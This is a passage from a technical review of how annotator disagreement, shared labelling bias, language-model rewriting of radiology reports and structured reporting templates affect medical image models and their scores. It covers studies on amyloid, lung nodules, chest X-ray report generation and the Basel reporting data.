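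Consensus worked much better in a larger experiment with images. Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, had five experts and two novices label the same 20,099 microscope images of brain tissue for three types of amyloid deposit, a build-up of protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained networks on each person's labels and on five consensus versions, from "at least one expert marked it" to "all five did". The consensus networks almost always did better than those trained on one expert's labels, even when tested against the individual experts' labels.

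The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why they disagree, but Wong and colleagues had over 300 times as many cases and no middle grades. Their test labels came from the same five experts as their training labels, so the experiment couldn't detect a mistake that all five made.

### Experience and lesion detection

In the reader studies, more experienced radiologists sometimes chose different labels and drew better outlines. In *Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists for training data*, Nomura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether a radiologist's experience also affects software trained on their labels. They used one program that finds lung nodules on CT scans and another that finds brain aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on MR scans.

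The researchers first trained each program on 50 scans that senior radiologists had marked. For each program, a group of twelve radiologists then marked the same 75 additional scans, and the researchers retrained a separate copy of the program on each radiologist's marks. They repeated both steps with another 75 scans. The nodule group had five board-certified radiologists and seven residents, and the aneurysm group had four and eight.

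Performance depended on who had marked the scans, but Nomura and colleagues found no direct correlation with years of experience. Retraining on one person's marks sometimes made the nodule program worse, which happened with three board-certified radiologists and one resident. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of experience. The radiologists also revised their marks after seeing the software's suggestions, which may have made the marks more alike in the first round. In the second round, each radiologist saw suggestions from the copy trained on their own earlier marks, which could have reinforced their habits.

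Nomura and colleagues also combined marks from several radiologists under three rules: keep a lesion if both of two radiologists marked it, if either did, or if either did and a third agreed. For nodules, the combined marks tended to give better results than one radiologist's marks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For aneurysms, the combined marks gave worse results, and the difference was significant for the residents and for the whole group.

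The researchers attribute this partly to missed lesions. In their earlier work, radiologists found 77.4% of nodules but only 64% of aneurysms. If radiologists miss aneurysms independently, the first rule would keep 41% of the aneurysms, the second 87% and the third 56%. The second rule should therefore have recovered most of the missed aneurysms, but the three rules didn't differ significantly, so missed lesions can't be the whole explanation. The second rule also keeps every false mark that either radiologist makes, which may have cancelled the benefit.

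### One network per expert

Researchers can easily see how far a model trained on outlines has adopted one person's habits by scoring it against everyone else's outlines. *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used MRI scans of 120 patients with cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. Four radiologists had each outlined the tumour in every patient. The researchers trained one network per radiologist and a joint model, ProSeg, which learns from all the outlines and takes as an input which radiologist to imitate. They scored the models using Dice coefficients.

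| Trained on the outlines of | Scored against radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Radiologist 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| All four (ProSeg) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

For each of the first three radiologists, the network trained on their own outlines performed best of the four separate networks. The first network scored 0.86 against radiologist 1 but 0.72 against two of the others, and a developer who tested it only against radiologist 1 would miss the difference. For radiologist 4, however, the first network matched the outlines better than the network trained on them did. Liu and colleagues explain that radiologist 4 drew smaller outlines, which are harder for a network to learn.

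ProSeg did better than the separate networks for all four radiologists. It was trained on four times as many outlines as each separate network, without blending them into one compromise. This result is a good reason to record who produced each label, which many public datasets don't do.

Liu and colleagues also tested lung nodules, but with four artificial annotators. Twelve radiologists had contributed outlines, and the researchers sorted each nodule's four outlines by size and assigned them to the artificial annotators in that order. The experiment shows that networks can learn to draw large or small outlines, but it provides little evidence about real radiologists.

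Something similar happens when people label text. *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification*, a 2024 study of PET-CT reports on lung cancer, trained a model on one annotator's labels, then compared its output with that annotator's labels and a second annotator's. For the spread of cancer to other organs, kappa was 0.81 with the first annotator and 0.75 with the second. For whether the report expressed uncertainty, it was 0.56 and 0.46. For lymph nodes, it was almost the same with both. The model apparently picked up the first annotator's personal judgement mostly where the reports were open to interpretation.

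### What coarse labels are worth

Annotators without medical training can often name a broad category but not the exact structure. In *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels*, Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) estimated how useful such annotators would be, using images from keyhole gallbladder surgery. They simulated these annotators rather than recruiting them, by replacing the eight original labels with four broader ones, so that "liver" and "gallbladder" both became "organ". A simulated medical annotator kept all eight labels.

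They trained two types of network, DeepLabV3 and FCN, on labels from different teams. The table gives average Dice scores.

| Simulated team | DeepLabV3 | FCN |
|---|---|---|
| One medical annotator | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| One medical, one non-medical | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| One medical, three non-medical | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Two medical | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Adding one medical annotator improved the model more than adding three non-medical ones. Each team member labelled a different part of the dataset, so adding an annotator also added images. The models were therefore trained on different sets of images, and the results show how much it helps to add images with coarse or fine labels.

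When a label is coarse, the network still predicts the fine categories, and the researchers add up its probabilities within each group. If it gives a pixel a 50% chance of being liver and a 30% chance of being gallbladder, it gives "organ" 80%. Training on the label "organ" can raise that total but doesn't directly show how to divide it between liver and gallbladder. This may be why the benefits were uneven. With DeepLabV3, adding three non-medical annotators to one medical annotator raised the score for one surgical instrument from 0.598 to 0.618, but lowered the score for the gastrointestinal tract from 0.241 to 0.214.

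A report that says "right lung" when another names the lung segment loses detail in much the same way. A developer could perhaps use it as a coarse label instead of treating it as a conflicting description. But the simulated laypeople never made a mistake, so labels from real laypeople would probably be less useful.

### Why a narrow pool is a separate problem

All these experiments deal with disagreement between annotators, but a shared bias causes none.

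Suppose annotators estimate what share of a lung is opaque. The pool as a whole tends to overestimate it by b, and each person's answer also varies around the pool's average with a standard deviation of s. Each answer is the true share plus b plus an individual error. Averaging n independent answers leaves b as it was but divides the variance of the individual errors by n:

Expected squared error = b² + s²/n

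With a shared bias of 0.10 and an individual spread of 0.20, this is 0.01 + 0.04/n.

| Annotators | From shared bias | From individual variation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first few annotators reduce the error a great deal, but it never falls below 0.01. The disagreement between annotators doesn't indicate this minimum, because the expected squared difference between two of them is 2s², or 0.08, whatever the shared bias b is. If b were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the annotators would agree just as well, but the minimum error would be nine times as high.

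Bias and variation also affect a trained model differently. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, modelled how three researchers outlined the prostate on 6,644 ultrasound images. Their model first gives each pixel a score τ, with a variance η² for the uncertainty in the image, and then adds a bias μ and a variance σ² for the annotator. The probability that this annotator marks the pixel as prostate is:

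p = Φ[(τ + μ) / √(1 + η² + σ²)]

Φ converts a score into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. Bias can move the probability past 50%, whereas variance can only move it closer to 50%. The second researcher had an estimated bias of −1.04 and a variance of 0.95. For a pixel with a score of 1 and no uncertainty in the image, the variance alone would lower the probability from 84% to 76%, and the bias alone would lower it to 48%.

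When Li, Huang and colleagues varied the two quantities, bias damaged calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) far more than the other did. They measured each person's bias against outlines that a clinician had made by correcting the three researchers' majority vote. Any bias that all three shared and the clinician missed would therefore also be in the reference standard.

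### Adding annotators from other pools

Shared bias shrinks if the annotators come from several pools with different biases. Suppose there are K pools of equal size, and that their biases are independent, average out to zero across all possible pools and have a typical size of b. The expected squared error is then:

b²/K + s²/n

With the same values as before:

| Annotators in total | One pool | Two pools | Four pools |
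|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0200 | 0.0150 | 0.0125 |
| 16 | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 0.0050 |

In this example, four annotators from four different pools do as well as sixteen from one pool, and even an unlimited number from one pool would be worth only five from five different pools. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

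Real annotator pools are rarely independent. Radiologists at two hospitals may have learned from the same textbooks and may omit the same findings for the same clinical reasons, and averaging across pools does not remove the bias they share. The 79 sites behind ReXGradient-160K are all in the United States, so they probably provide less variety than 79 independent sites would.

Labels can also differ between hospitals that follow the same instructions. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, annotators from several hospitals marked points around a heart valve on public CT scans under a common protocol. Some systematic differences remained, such as where two hospitals placed one of the points. Each annotator marked only 20 scans, and the differences may reflect the individuals as much as their hospitals.

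Adding a second pool can also increase the error. If two large pools have equal weight, the remaining bias is the average of their biases. When the first pool's bias is +0.10, a second pool reduces the error only if its bias lies between −0.30 and +0.10. A bias of −0.10 would cancel the first, but a bias of +0.30 would raise the average to 0.20 and the error floor from 0.01 to 0.04.

If the second pool has the same bias as the first and its members are less consistent, it adds only noise. For example, if four annotators with a spread of 0.20 are joined by four with the same bias and a spread of 0.60, the expected squared error of the plain average rises from 0.02 to 0.035. Giving the less consistent annotators less weight would avoid this, but the developer would have to know who they are.

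The best choice of pool can depend on how many annotators a project can afford. *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a theoretical paper on combining forecasts, shows that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the type whose errors are least correlated. For example, a pool with a bias of 0.10 and a spread of 0.20 is better than one with a bias of 0.05 and a spread of 0.40 if there are fewer than 16 annotators, but worse if there are more than 16.

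These formulas apply to numbers, and a developer can't average two written descriptions the same way. A model trained on text from several pools is exposed to every pool's writing habits. If each pool describes only its own hospital's images, a contrastive model could match the pool's wording to markers in those images, as Gao and colleagues' theory predicts. Having each pool describe images from several hospitals would make this matching harder.

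### No test yet of who writes the text

A search of the literature found no study that varied the mix of specialties among the people who write text for a medical vision-language model. It is therefore unclear whether adding emergency physicians or lung specialists to a pool of radiologists would improve such a model.

The closest experiment on annotator specialty had people label existing reports. Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, trained a text model to classify reports from King's College Hospital in London as normal or abnormal. F1 was 0.90 when the training labels came from a neuroradiologist and 0.76 when they came from a neurologist, who had ten years' clinical experience and six months of training for the task. They suggest that people outside radiology may misread technical wording, such as when a report describes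 the MRI signal that tiny bleeds produce instead of using the word "microhaemorrhages".

There was only one labeller of each type, so the gap could reflect differences between individuals rather than between types of labeller. A consensus of neuroradiologists also set the reference standard, which favours a fellow neuroradiologist who shares their conventions. The labellers worked from existing reports by neuroradiologists, so the experiment measures how well each person read those reports, not what a neurologist would have written about the same scan.

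*Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) trains vision-language models on photographs of the back of the eye, paired with text from simple templates, more varied templates, medical reports or scientific literature. It uses the same architecture and training schedule for each. But each source of text came with its own images, and the paper compares kinds of document, not the specialties of their writers.

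## Experiments that rewrite the text, and how they are scored

Developers can also standardise reports after radiologists have written them, usually by having a language model rewrite the text. In most experiments, researchers then train a model on the new text, have it write reports and score these against radiologists' own. A higher score may mean that the model recognises more in the image, or only that its style is closer to that of the test reports.

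### The same findings in another style

Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of style by keeping the models' reports unchanged and rewriting the radiologists' reports that served as the reference standard. They defined 12 rewrites, such as adding headings or condensing the normal findings, based on their eight axes of variation. OpenAI's language model o3 wrote each version. Given a second prompt, o3 then checked that a treating doctor would make the same decisions and that the version contained the intended change. If a version failed, o3 tried again, making at most five attempts in all.

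Thirteen radiologists then compared 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They judged 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and found minor discrepancies in 9.4%. In the other six pairs (1.2%), they found major discrepancies, which could change treatment. They were instructed to treat an exact measurement and the word "moderate" as equivalent, so some of the pairs they judged equivalent differ in detail.

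Nine models wrote Findings for 13,533 studies from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, IU X-ray and ReXGradient-160K. In one IU X-ray case, a model missed a stable granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly ruled out pleural abnormalities. Its report scored 0.833 on GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to match findings. The same report scored 0 against an equivalent reference that summarised the normal findings more briefly, because GREEN no longer found a match for the statement about the pleura. A score of 0 gives the model no credit for what it got right, while 0.833 is too high for a report that misses an abnormality.

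To compare scoring methods, Jeong and colleagues calculated how far each rewrite moved the average score for each of the 36 combinations of model and collection. They measured each change in units of the original scores' standard deviation. The table gives the width of the middle half of these changes. This width would be zero if a rewrite moved every average by the same amount.

| Score | What it compares | Average over the rewrites | Most disruptive rewrite |
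|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | Abnormal findings, judged by a language model | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | Normal and abnormal findings, judged by a language model | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | Clinical terms | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | A combination of several other scores | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph F1 | Clinical terms and the relations between them | 0.741 | 1.542 |

CRIMSON scores varied the least, partly because CRIMSON ignores normal findings. Moving content between the Findings and the Impression caused some of the largest changes in any score, but the experiment exaggerates these changes because it scored only the Findings.

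Style can also change which model scores best. On MIMIC-CXR with the original references, the model Libra scored significantly better than the model CheXOne under RadCliQ-v1. Libra kept that lead under only 2 of the 12 rewrites. The two models tied under 4, and CheXOne was significantly ahead under 6. Most comparisons were more stable. Under the median rewrite, 7.0% of pairwise comparisons by RadCliQ-v1 both changed order and led to a different statistical conclusion.

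Some of the changes in score come from the models' usual wording. MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its ReXGradient reports, whereas MedGemma used it in 0.7% and tended to describe the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) separately. Merging such structures into broader terms in the references improved MedVersa's score by 0.07 and lowered MedGemma's by 0.13, although both models' reports were unchanged.

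A rewriting method that changes a model's style can raise the model's score without making it better at reading images. The risk is greatest when the new style resembles that of the test reports.

### High scores for almost identical reports

Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, describe a more extreme case. They trained a model on 60,000 examples from ReXGradient-160K, half from women and half from men, and had it write reports for 2,000 images. They varied only whether the model always chose the most likely next word or picked at random among likely words, with a "temperature" setting that controls how often it picks less likely ones.

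| | Radiologists | Most likely word | Random, temperature 0.3 | Random, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that were unique | 82.5% | 0.3% | 36.3% | 97.1% |
| BERTScore F1 (similarity of meaning) | – | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | – | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Of the three methods, choosing the most likely word scored best, though it produced only about six different reports for 2,000 images. Methods of this kind left the model using 22 to 38 terms, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary. "Mastectomy" was no longer associated with women, nor "AICD" (an implanted defibrillator) with men, most likely because the model had almost stopped using these words. A standard report of a normal chest matches much of what radiologists write, so a model can score well without mentioning what is unusual about a patient.

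Random sampling restored many of the missing terms, but not always for the right patients. Radiologists used "pneumothorax" about equally for both sexes, but in the text the model generated at a temperature of 0.3, the term was strongly associated with men. No clinician checked which restored terms were correct.

The collapse was milder in LLaVA-Rad, another report-writing model. On ReXGradient, the share of unique reports rose from 45.7% when the model always chose the most likely word to 91.1% when it sampled words at random, yet the similarity scores differed by no more than 2%. Parikh and colleagues didn't vary the training text, so they can't show that standardised reports make a model more repetitive. But an experiment scored only on similarity could easily miss such an effect. Counting unique reports and distinct clinical terms would be an easy way to check for it.

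### Adding normal findings

Radiologists often leave out normal findings, and in *SemEnrich*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) tried to add them back. Their software grouped the sentences in ReXGradient's Findings sections by meaning, so that "lung volumes are normal" and "normal lung volumes" went in the same group. A language model labelled each group normal or abnormal based on one of its sentences. Two groups counted as compatible if they occurred together in at least three reports and passed a low threshold for relative frequency.

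The method added to each report one sentence from each of several normal groups, chosen to be compatible with everything in the report and with one another, until no other group would fit. When several sets of additions were possible, training used a randomly chosen one each time the model trained on the report. The test reports stayed as the radiologists had written them.

Nobody checked the additions against the images. In a smaller experiment on MIMIC-CXR, Gulluk and Gevaert estimated that 99.8% of the additions came from sentences that described something normal, but this doesn't show whether the sentences were true of the patients whose reports were changed. The same experiment added a sentence ruling out both effusion and pneumothorax to 19.6% of reports. At the rate Kobayashi and colleagues found for unmentioned effusions, about a fifth of these sentences would be false, although effusions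 were unusually common in the Kobayashi sample. The method also added "no osseous abnormalities" to 21.8% of reports. This phrase rules out chronic bone changes, which the IU X-ray annotators tended to miss.

The compatibility rule assumes that statements found in the same report don't contradict each other. But one of the paper's example reports describes the lungs as clear and also mentions airspace disease in the right upper lobe. If a few other reports have the same inconsistency, the method could add "lungs are clear" to a report of airspace disease.

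Gulluk and Gevaert trained five language models, five times each, on the original and the expanded reports. They also tested a version with the same number of randomly chosen sentences. The table gives average scores as percentages. METEOR measures shared words and gives extra weight to how much of the reference a report covers. CheXbert F1 compares the disease labels that software extracts from the report and the reference.

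| Score | Original reports | With normal findings added | With random sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 25.95 | 29.62 | 28.00 |
| BERTScore F1 | 67.29 | 69.54 | 66.91 |
| RadGraph F1 | 25.72 | 27.64 | 22.90 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 36.03 | 36.90 | 28.16 |
| CheXbert F1, 5 labels | 20.95 | 22.06 | 20.63 |

Longer reports clearly raise some scores. Adding random sentences raised METEOR by 2 points, even though many of them must have been false. Gulluk and Gevaert warn that some word-overlap scores favour longer reports, and they rely mainly on the other measures.

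The evidence for better disease detection is weak. The abstract reports a 5.30% gain in CheXbert F1, but this is a relative increase. The five-label score rose by 1.1 points, from 20.95 to 22.06. Repeated training of the same model produced standard deviations of roughly 2 to 6 points, so chance could easily account for the gain. For one of the five models, the score fell from 31.90 to 24.93. The gain in RadGraph F1 is more reliable because the runs varied less, but RadGraph F1 also rises when statements of normal findings match.

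The random sentences are a poor control as well. They were chosen without regard to whether they described normal findings, and in the MIMIC-CXR experiment 703 of the 836 groups were abnormal. If the proportions in ReXGradient were similar, the control mostly added sentences about diseases that the patients didn't have. A fairer comparison would have added common normal sentences without the compatibility rule.

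On MIMIC-CXR, the method raised CheXbert F1 from 52.7 to 55.8, but the result depended on the software used to measure sentence similarity. With PubMedBERT, a language model for biomedical text, BLEU-1 (the share of single words in common) rose from 23.9 to 36.6, while CheXbert F1 barely changed, from 52.7 to 52.8. Word overlap can evidently improve a lot with almost no change in the diseases a model reports.

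Normal statements can also hide differences in how well models detect disease. Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, compared several CT image networks by having a language model write reports from their output. Their own network led the best competitor by 9 F1 points when they scored only statements about abnormalities, but some competitors scored slightly higher when they included the far more numerous normal statements.

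### Extending captions with textbook language

A language model can also add text to a caption without using the image. In *Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI*, Gadgil and Bigverdi (2024) started with 44,314 captions from medical articles. The captions averaged about 35 tokens (words or parts of words), and CLIP, the contrastive model that Gadgil and Bigverdi wanted to train, accepts at most 77. They trained two language models on four dermatology textbooks to produce the four sentences that follow a given sentence. These language models then continued the captions in the same way.

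After training CLIP on the longer captions, they tested whether it could recognise 48 features, such as "plaque" or "scale", in 3,230 photographs of skin.

| Captions used to train CLIP | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None (the original CLIP) | 0.572 |
| Original captions | 0.636 |
| Extended by GPT-3.5 without textbook training | 0.639 |
| Extended by GPT-2 trained on textbooks | 0.642 |
| Extended by GPT-3.5 trained on textbooks | 0.648 |

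Training on skin images with their original captions helped far more than extending the captions did. The best extended captions improved the result for only 26 of the 48 features. The paper reports one result per model and no range across repeated training runs, so the difference of 0.012 may be due to chance.

GPT-2's continuations sometimes strayed from the caption into strings of medical terms, yet they did slightly better than those from the untrained GPT-3.5. Medical vocabulary may be useful in itself, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect false descriptions. CLIP also cut off text after 77 tokens, while the language models could write up to 512, so it may not have processed much of the new text. Gadgil and Bigverdi warn that language models can invent facts. Inventions could look quite convincing here, because a model given a caption that names a disease may add the disease's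 textbook features, whether or not they are visible in the photograph.

### Sorting and shortening CT reports

Wald and colleagues rewrote reports while developing COLIPRI, a family of models for chest CT. Their training set had 22,676 scans with reports from an Istanbul hospital. The language model GPT-4o sorted every sentence of the Findings into one of eight subsections:

- image quality
- lungs and airways
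- pleura
- mediastinum and hila (where the vessels and airways enter the lungs)
- cardiovascular structures
- bones and soft tissues
- tubes, lines and devices
- upper abdomen

It also wrote short versions of the sentences and labelled each one as a positive finding (something abnormal) or a negative one (something normal).

They tested two simpler changes separately from the sorting. One randomly shuffled a report's sentences during training, and the other sometimes replaced the full report with its short version. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct match in its top five when pairing images with reports, followed by three AUCs. The first AUC is for a small classifier trained on top of the image network. The other two are for recognising abnormalities from text alone, using either averages of full reports or short phrases such as "no nodule present".

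| Training text | Match in first five | AUC, trained classifier | AUC, full reports | AUC, short phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6% | 83.1% | 76.5% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled | 28.6% | 83.9% | 76.6% | 69.2% |
| Shuffled, short version 10% of the time | 29.0% | 83.8% | 77.9% | 71.2% |
| Shuffled, short version 75% of the time | 25.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 68.2% |

Shuffling had its largest effect on matching. This fits Gao and colleagues' theory that sentence order can become a cue, and is more direct evidence for it than their own experiments provide. Shuffling also makes the text less standardised, because it replaces the radiologist's habitual order with a random one rather than a common one.

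The short sentences were more useful in a further training task. The model received a finding such as "pleural effusion" and its negation, "No pleural effusion", and had to choose which one fitted the scan. In the final COLIPRI model, this task raised AUC from 74.1% to 81.7% for short phrases, but only from 80.5% to 81.9% for full reports. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on the kind of phrase that the test used.

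If a subsection of a report contained no abnormality, Wald and colleagues borrowed abnormal findings from the same subsection of other reports and treated them as false for the original report's scan. A finding that the radiologist saw but didn't mention could therefore become a wrong training example. The test can't reveal this weakness in the task because its labels also came from reports and would usually contain the same omission.

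No experiment compared the eight subsections with unsorted text, so the effect of sorting alone was not measured. Wald and colleagues used the sorted reports mainly to train the model to reconstruct a report from the scan. Adding that task raised the share of correct matches in the first five from 13.5% to 19.4%, but had little effect on the quality of the reports that a language model later wrote from the network's output.

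The headings created a new shortcut. In the reconstruction task, the model saw the headings but not the words beneath them. Subsections tend to be longer when they describe disease, so the model could infer whether an abnormality was present from the number of hidden words between two headings. Wald and colleagues avoided this by moving all the headings to the start of the report.

They also had GPT-4o retranslate the Turkish originals, expecting better medical English than in the existing translation. AUC for the trained classifier hardly changed (83.0% against 83.1%), and on the short-phrase test it fell from 66.9% to 60.1%. They describe that test as their noisiest measure, so the new translation may not have been worse, but it clearly wasn't a general improvement.

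### Fixed headings and a house style

In 2025, Delbrouck and colleagues introduced Structured Radiology Report Generation, which rewrites reports under fixed headings. According to Li, Renner and colleagues, GPT-4 sorts free-text reports from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus into standard anatomical sections. Delbrouck and colleagues argue that differences in style make generated reports less consistent and evaluation less reliable.

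Omissions are easier to notice under headings than in free text. If the "Pleura" heading is empty, a developer knows that the report doesn't cover the pleura. But GPT-4 might fill the gap with "normal", which carries the same risk as SemEnrich's additions.

Fixed headings also complicate scoring. When Jeong and colleagues put their references into a structured format, some average RadCliQ-v1 scores shifted by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations. A model trained on structured reports needs structured references, so its score can't be compared directly with that of a model tested on free text.

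Li, Renner and colleagues got a much larger gain by teaching a model the style of one collection, CheXpert Plus. They used a language model to list the conventions shared by pairs of reports, and merged similar items into rules on tone, word choice, expressions of doubt and structure. They then trained MedGemma on 25,245 images and reports, with the rules and five required section headings in the instructions for every example.

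On 2,000 new images, BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of four words, rose from 0.006 to 0.308, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.171 to 0.484. The starting scores came from MedGemma before this training had exposed it to the collection's five-part format. An accurate report with different headings and phrasing could also have scored close to zero. Li, Renner and colleagues attribute much of the gain to format and say the scores are evidence of style, not clinical accuracy, which they didn't measure.

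The experiment can't show that the rules helped even with style, because the researchers didn't test a model trained on the same 25,245 reports without the rules. That training would also have taught the model the usual headings and phrases, so almost all of the gain could have come from ordinary training.

### Removing references to earlier scans

Some rewriting removes information that the image doesn't show. Salcan, Ging and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision–Language Models for Radiology*, built RefRad2D from a decade of CT and MRI examinations at a university hospital in Germany. It pairs 1.2 million single slices with captions. The original text often compared a scan with an earlier one, for example by noting that a lesion had grown. A model trained on such text can learn to report growth even though a single slice can't show it. A language model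 therefore rewrote the captions to remove these comparisons and keep the current findings.

Removing the comparison from "the lesion has grown" is easy, because the sentence still implies that there is a lesion. "The heart is unchanged" is harder, because an enlarged heart can be unchanged too. Jeong and colleagues' instructions to o3 include an example that moves comparisons from the Findings to the Impression and, in doing so, describes "unchanged" heart and lung-root contours as "normal". The earlier report might justify that change, but the original sentence alone doesn't.

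The rewritten text also still reflects what the radiologist learned from the deleted comparison. If "trace residual effusion" becomes "trace effusion", the caption may match the image no better than before, and the mismatch is harder to spot without the word "residual".

Salcan and colleagues tested their whole collection by adding it to the training data for two sets of questions about medical images, Slake and VQA-RAD. On open questions, F1 rose from 86.9% to 87.7% for Slake and from 47.9% to 50.7% for VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD's closed questions, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 64.7%. They didn't test the original captions against the rewritten ones, and the added data included translated captions, generated questions and anatomical outlines, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of removing comparisons.

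A language model scored the generated captions. Its marks had agreed closely with those of three radiologists (a correlation of 0.977), but that check used 200 questions and answers from VQA-RAD, which are much simpler than captions. In one published example, a generated caption described nodular densities as "most likely postinflammatory", although the reference mentioned only a round lesion of about 6 mm. The judge still gave it 0.75 out of 1 and called the additions plausible. A judge needs to catch plausible additions like these if the training text might contain invented findings.

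### Invented findings, lost doubt and uniform style

Even careful rewriting introduces some errors. If the 1.2% rate of major discrepancies in Jeong and colleagues' sample held for all 227,835 reports in MIMIC-CXR, one round of rewriting would change roughly 2,800 of them in ways that could affect treatment. This estimate is rough because it rests on six cases. It also comes from a process that included an automatic check after every rewrite.

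Random errors may do little damage, since Durugöl and colleagues' model lost little performance when they reversed marks at random. The normal findings that SemEnrich invents are more worrying because it adds them where the radiologist wrote nothing, and radiologists seem to omit some findings more often in very sick patients. The false statements could therefore be more common in particular wards or among patients with support devices, and a model could learn that pattern.

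The loss of uncertainty affects some conditions much more than others. Li, Renner and colleagues used CheXbert to label mentions of findings in CheXpert Plus as positive, negative or uncertain.

| Condition | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Share uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4,847 | 3,322 | 19,367 | 70% |
| Atelectasis | 33,851 | 727 | 34,401 | 50% |
| Pleural effusion | 89,267 | 36,290 | 7,614 | 6% |

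A rewrite that sorts every finding into present or absent would do little harm to statements about effusions, but it would require guessing for most mentions of pneumonia. COLIPRI's labels have this limitation. One of the reports that Wald and colleagues quote describes a 15 mm lesion in the left lung as "possibly a cyst". A single positive label for that sentence can't show that the lesion is certain but the cyst is not. The full sentence does show this, so the harm depends on whether the developer trains on the text or only on the label.

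Imposing a common style is safer than inventing content if it changes only wording and order, but its rules tend to follow how most reports are written. In Li, Renner and colleagues' sample of 2,000 reports, 1,529 fell into one group. Another group of 107 was less concise and discussed clinical implications at greater length. Concise writing became one of the rules, so a model that follows them is less likely to learn the kind of explanation in those 107 reports. A single style can also disadvantage a model in another hospital, where readers and reference reports follow different conventions. Jeong and colleagues recommend testing models against several equivalent references for broad comparisons, and against local references before use in a particular hospital.

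Developers could also vary the style during training instead of standardising it. If a model sees the same report in a different order or wording each time, the writer's habits become less useful for telling reports apart. Wald and colleagues shuffled the order of sentences, which improved results on all four of their measures without adding findings to the reports or removing expressions of doubt. Nobody seems to have compared varied wording with a single house style on the same images.

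## Comparative studies of reporting templates and labelling instructions

A hospital or developer can also standardise descriptions as people write or label them. A reporting template is a form for the report, a controlled vocabulary is a list of approved terms, and a labelling instruction tells annotators what to mark and how. *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021), a review of 63 studies, distinguishes templates that fix only the layout from those that fix the content through menus or buttons.

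Pleural effusion shows how the four differ.

| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Template with headings | The report has a place for the pleura | What the radiologist writes there |
| Template with menus | The radiologist picks a grade for each side | Where "mild" ends and "moderate" begins |
| Controlled vocabulary | Everyone writes "pleural effusion" instead of "pleural fluid" | Whether anyone mentions it |
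| Labelling instruction | Whether a slightly blunted angle at the base of the lung counts as an effusion | Whether the annotator notices it |

Radiologists at University Hospital Aachen in Germany grade effusion from a menu with five options: none, questionable, mild, moderate and severe. The "questionable" option lets them record some of their doubt.

The best-known controlled vocabularies include RadLex, for radiology in general, and the Fleischner glossary, for chest imaging. In one study reviewed by Nobel and colleagues, radiologists who received menus of preferred phrases for normal abdominal organs then used those phrases more often and ambiguous terms less often.

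### Ten years of reports in Basel

Two of the four radiology divisions at University Hospital Basel, body and cardiothoracic, switched to templates in January 2016. The musculoskeletal division continued with free text, and neuroradiology mostly did too, although it introduced a few templates in 2019. In *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2023) compared 747,393 reports from before and after the switch, covering January 2011 to June 2020.

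The divisions that switched to templates also discouraged hedging and vague words such as "prominent", so the study measures the combined effect of templates and language rules. For CT, MRI and ultrasound, the templates covered only the Findings, and radiologists still dictated the Impression as prose.

Vosshenrich and colleagues used software to turn each report into 20 numbers based on its words and their order, then reduced these to a point on a two-dimensional map. They measured how widely the reports for each type of examination were spread around their average position, where a smaller spread means more uniform text.

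| Reports | Spread in 2014 | Spread in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions that switched, overall | 21.9 | 15.9 | −27.4% |
| MR angiography of the leg arteries | 15.2 | 1.8 | −88.2% |
| CT after multiple injuries | 23.2 | 10.5 | −54.7% |
| Chest radiographs, patient lying down | 28.7 | 21.1 | −26.5% |
| Chest CT | 24.5 | 23.9 | −2.5% |
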